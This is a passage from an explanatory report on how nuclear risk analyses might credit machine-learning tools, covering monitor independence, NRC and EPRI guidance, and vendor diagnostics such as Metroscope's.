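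But if half of the wrong advice comes from a failed sensor that the monitor also reads, and the monitor misses all of those cases, the estimate is 9.8 in a million. Nearly all of the benefit is gone, so the monitor's independence matters as much as its detection rate. A zero-credit analysis can also include the monitor, because counting the wrong advice it blocks lowers the estimated harm without crediting the tool with any benefit.

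Adelard also assumes that developers finish training a model before the plant uses it. If a model keeps learning during operation, the developer has to show that every possible change in its behavior is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

### Whether anyone has accepted a number

A limited search in early December 2026 found no regulator that had accepted a numerical PRA credit for a machine-learning tool, although there may be an unpublished or less prominent approval. The NRC has general routes for requesting credit. In June 2026 it issued *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026), which describes an acceptable approach to evaluating changes across reactor technologies. An applicant would still have to supply the error rates and crew data for the AI.

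Equipment monitoring may receive risk credit sooner than tools that advise operators. According to Iyengar, NRC staff are developing a framework for machine-learning monitors of passive components, which would cover the monitor's autonomy, reliability and explainability. The staff are also investigating condition monitoring of check valves as an alternative to quarterly tests. At the meeting where Iyengar spoke, TerraPower said it intended to use continuous monitoring to meet code requirements at its planned Wyoming reactor (NRC, *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring*, 2026).

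Approving such a program could implicitly grant a risk credit. If the NRC accepted a monitor in place of a quarterly test, the analyst would have to assume a value for the monitor's coverage to calculate the valve's unavailability. An approval based on engineering judgment might not include that value, so the PRA could use a number the NRC had never reviewed.

Metroscope, a supplier of diagnostic software, proposed a more explicit route in the same set of slides. Its diagnoses would feed a risk model, and analysts would use an "auditable evidence package" to revise their inputs once the software had demonstrated its ability. Metroscope describes its diagnostics as 90 percent reliable in steam cycles. Before entering that figure as coverage, an analyst would need to know which faults it includes, how often the software raises false alarms, and whether a diagnosis arrives early enough to act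 on.

EPRI's published work offers parts of a method for deciding risk credit. EPRI (2026) describes risk-informed decisions as combining PRA results with defense in depth, safety margins and performance monitoring, so a favorable calculation wouldn't be enough by itself. EPRI (2025) outlines a framework for digital systems that includes guides on unsafe control actions, software failures and human loss scenarios. These guides could help an analyst find the harmful branches that a zero-credit model must contain.

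The same limited search found no EPRI proposal for how much credit an AI tool should receive. At the NRC's symposium in March 2026, EPRI presented a shared AI platform for retrieving knowledge and supporting decisions across the industry, which Austin (2026) describes in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*. If control room crews began to use such an assistant during disturbances, an analyst would have to trace its advice and model the harm it could cause, even if the plant claimed no credit for the assistant.
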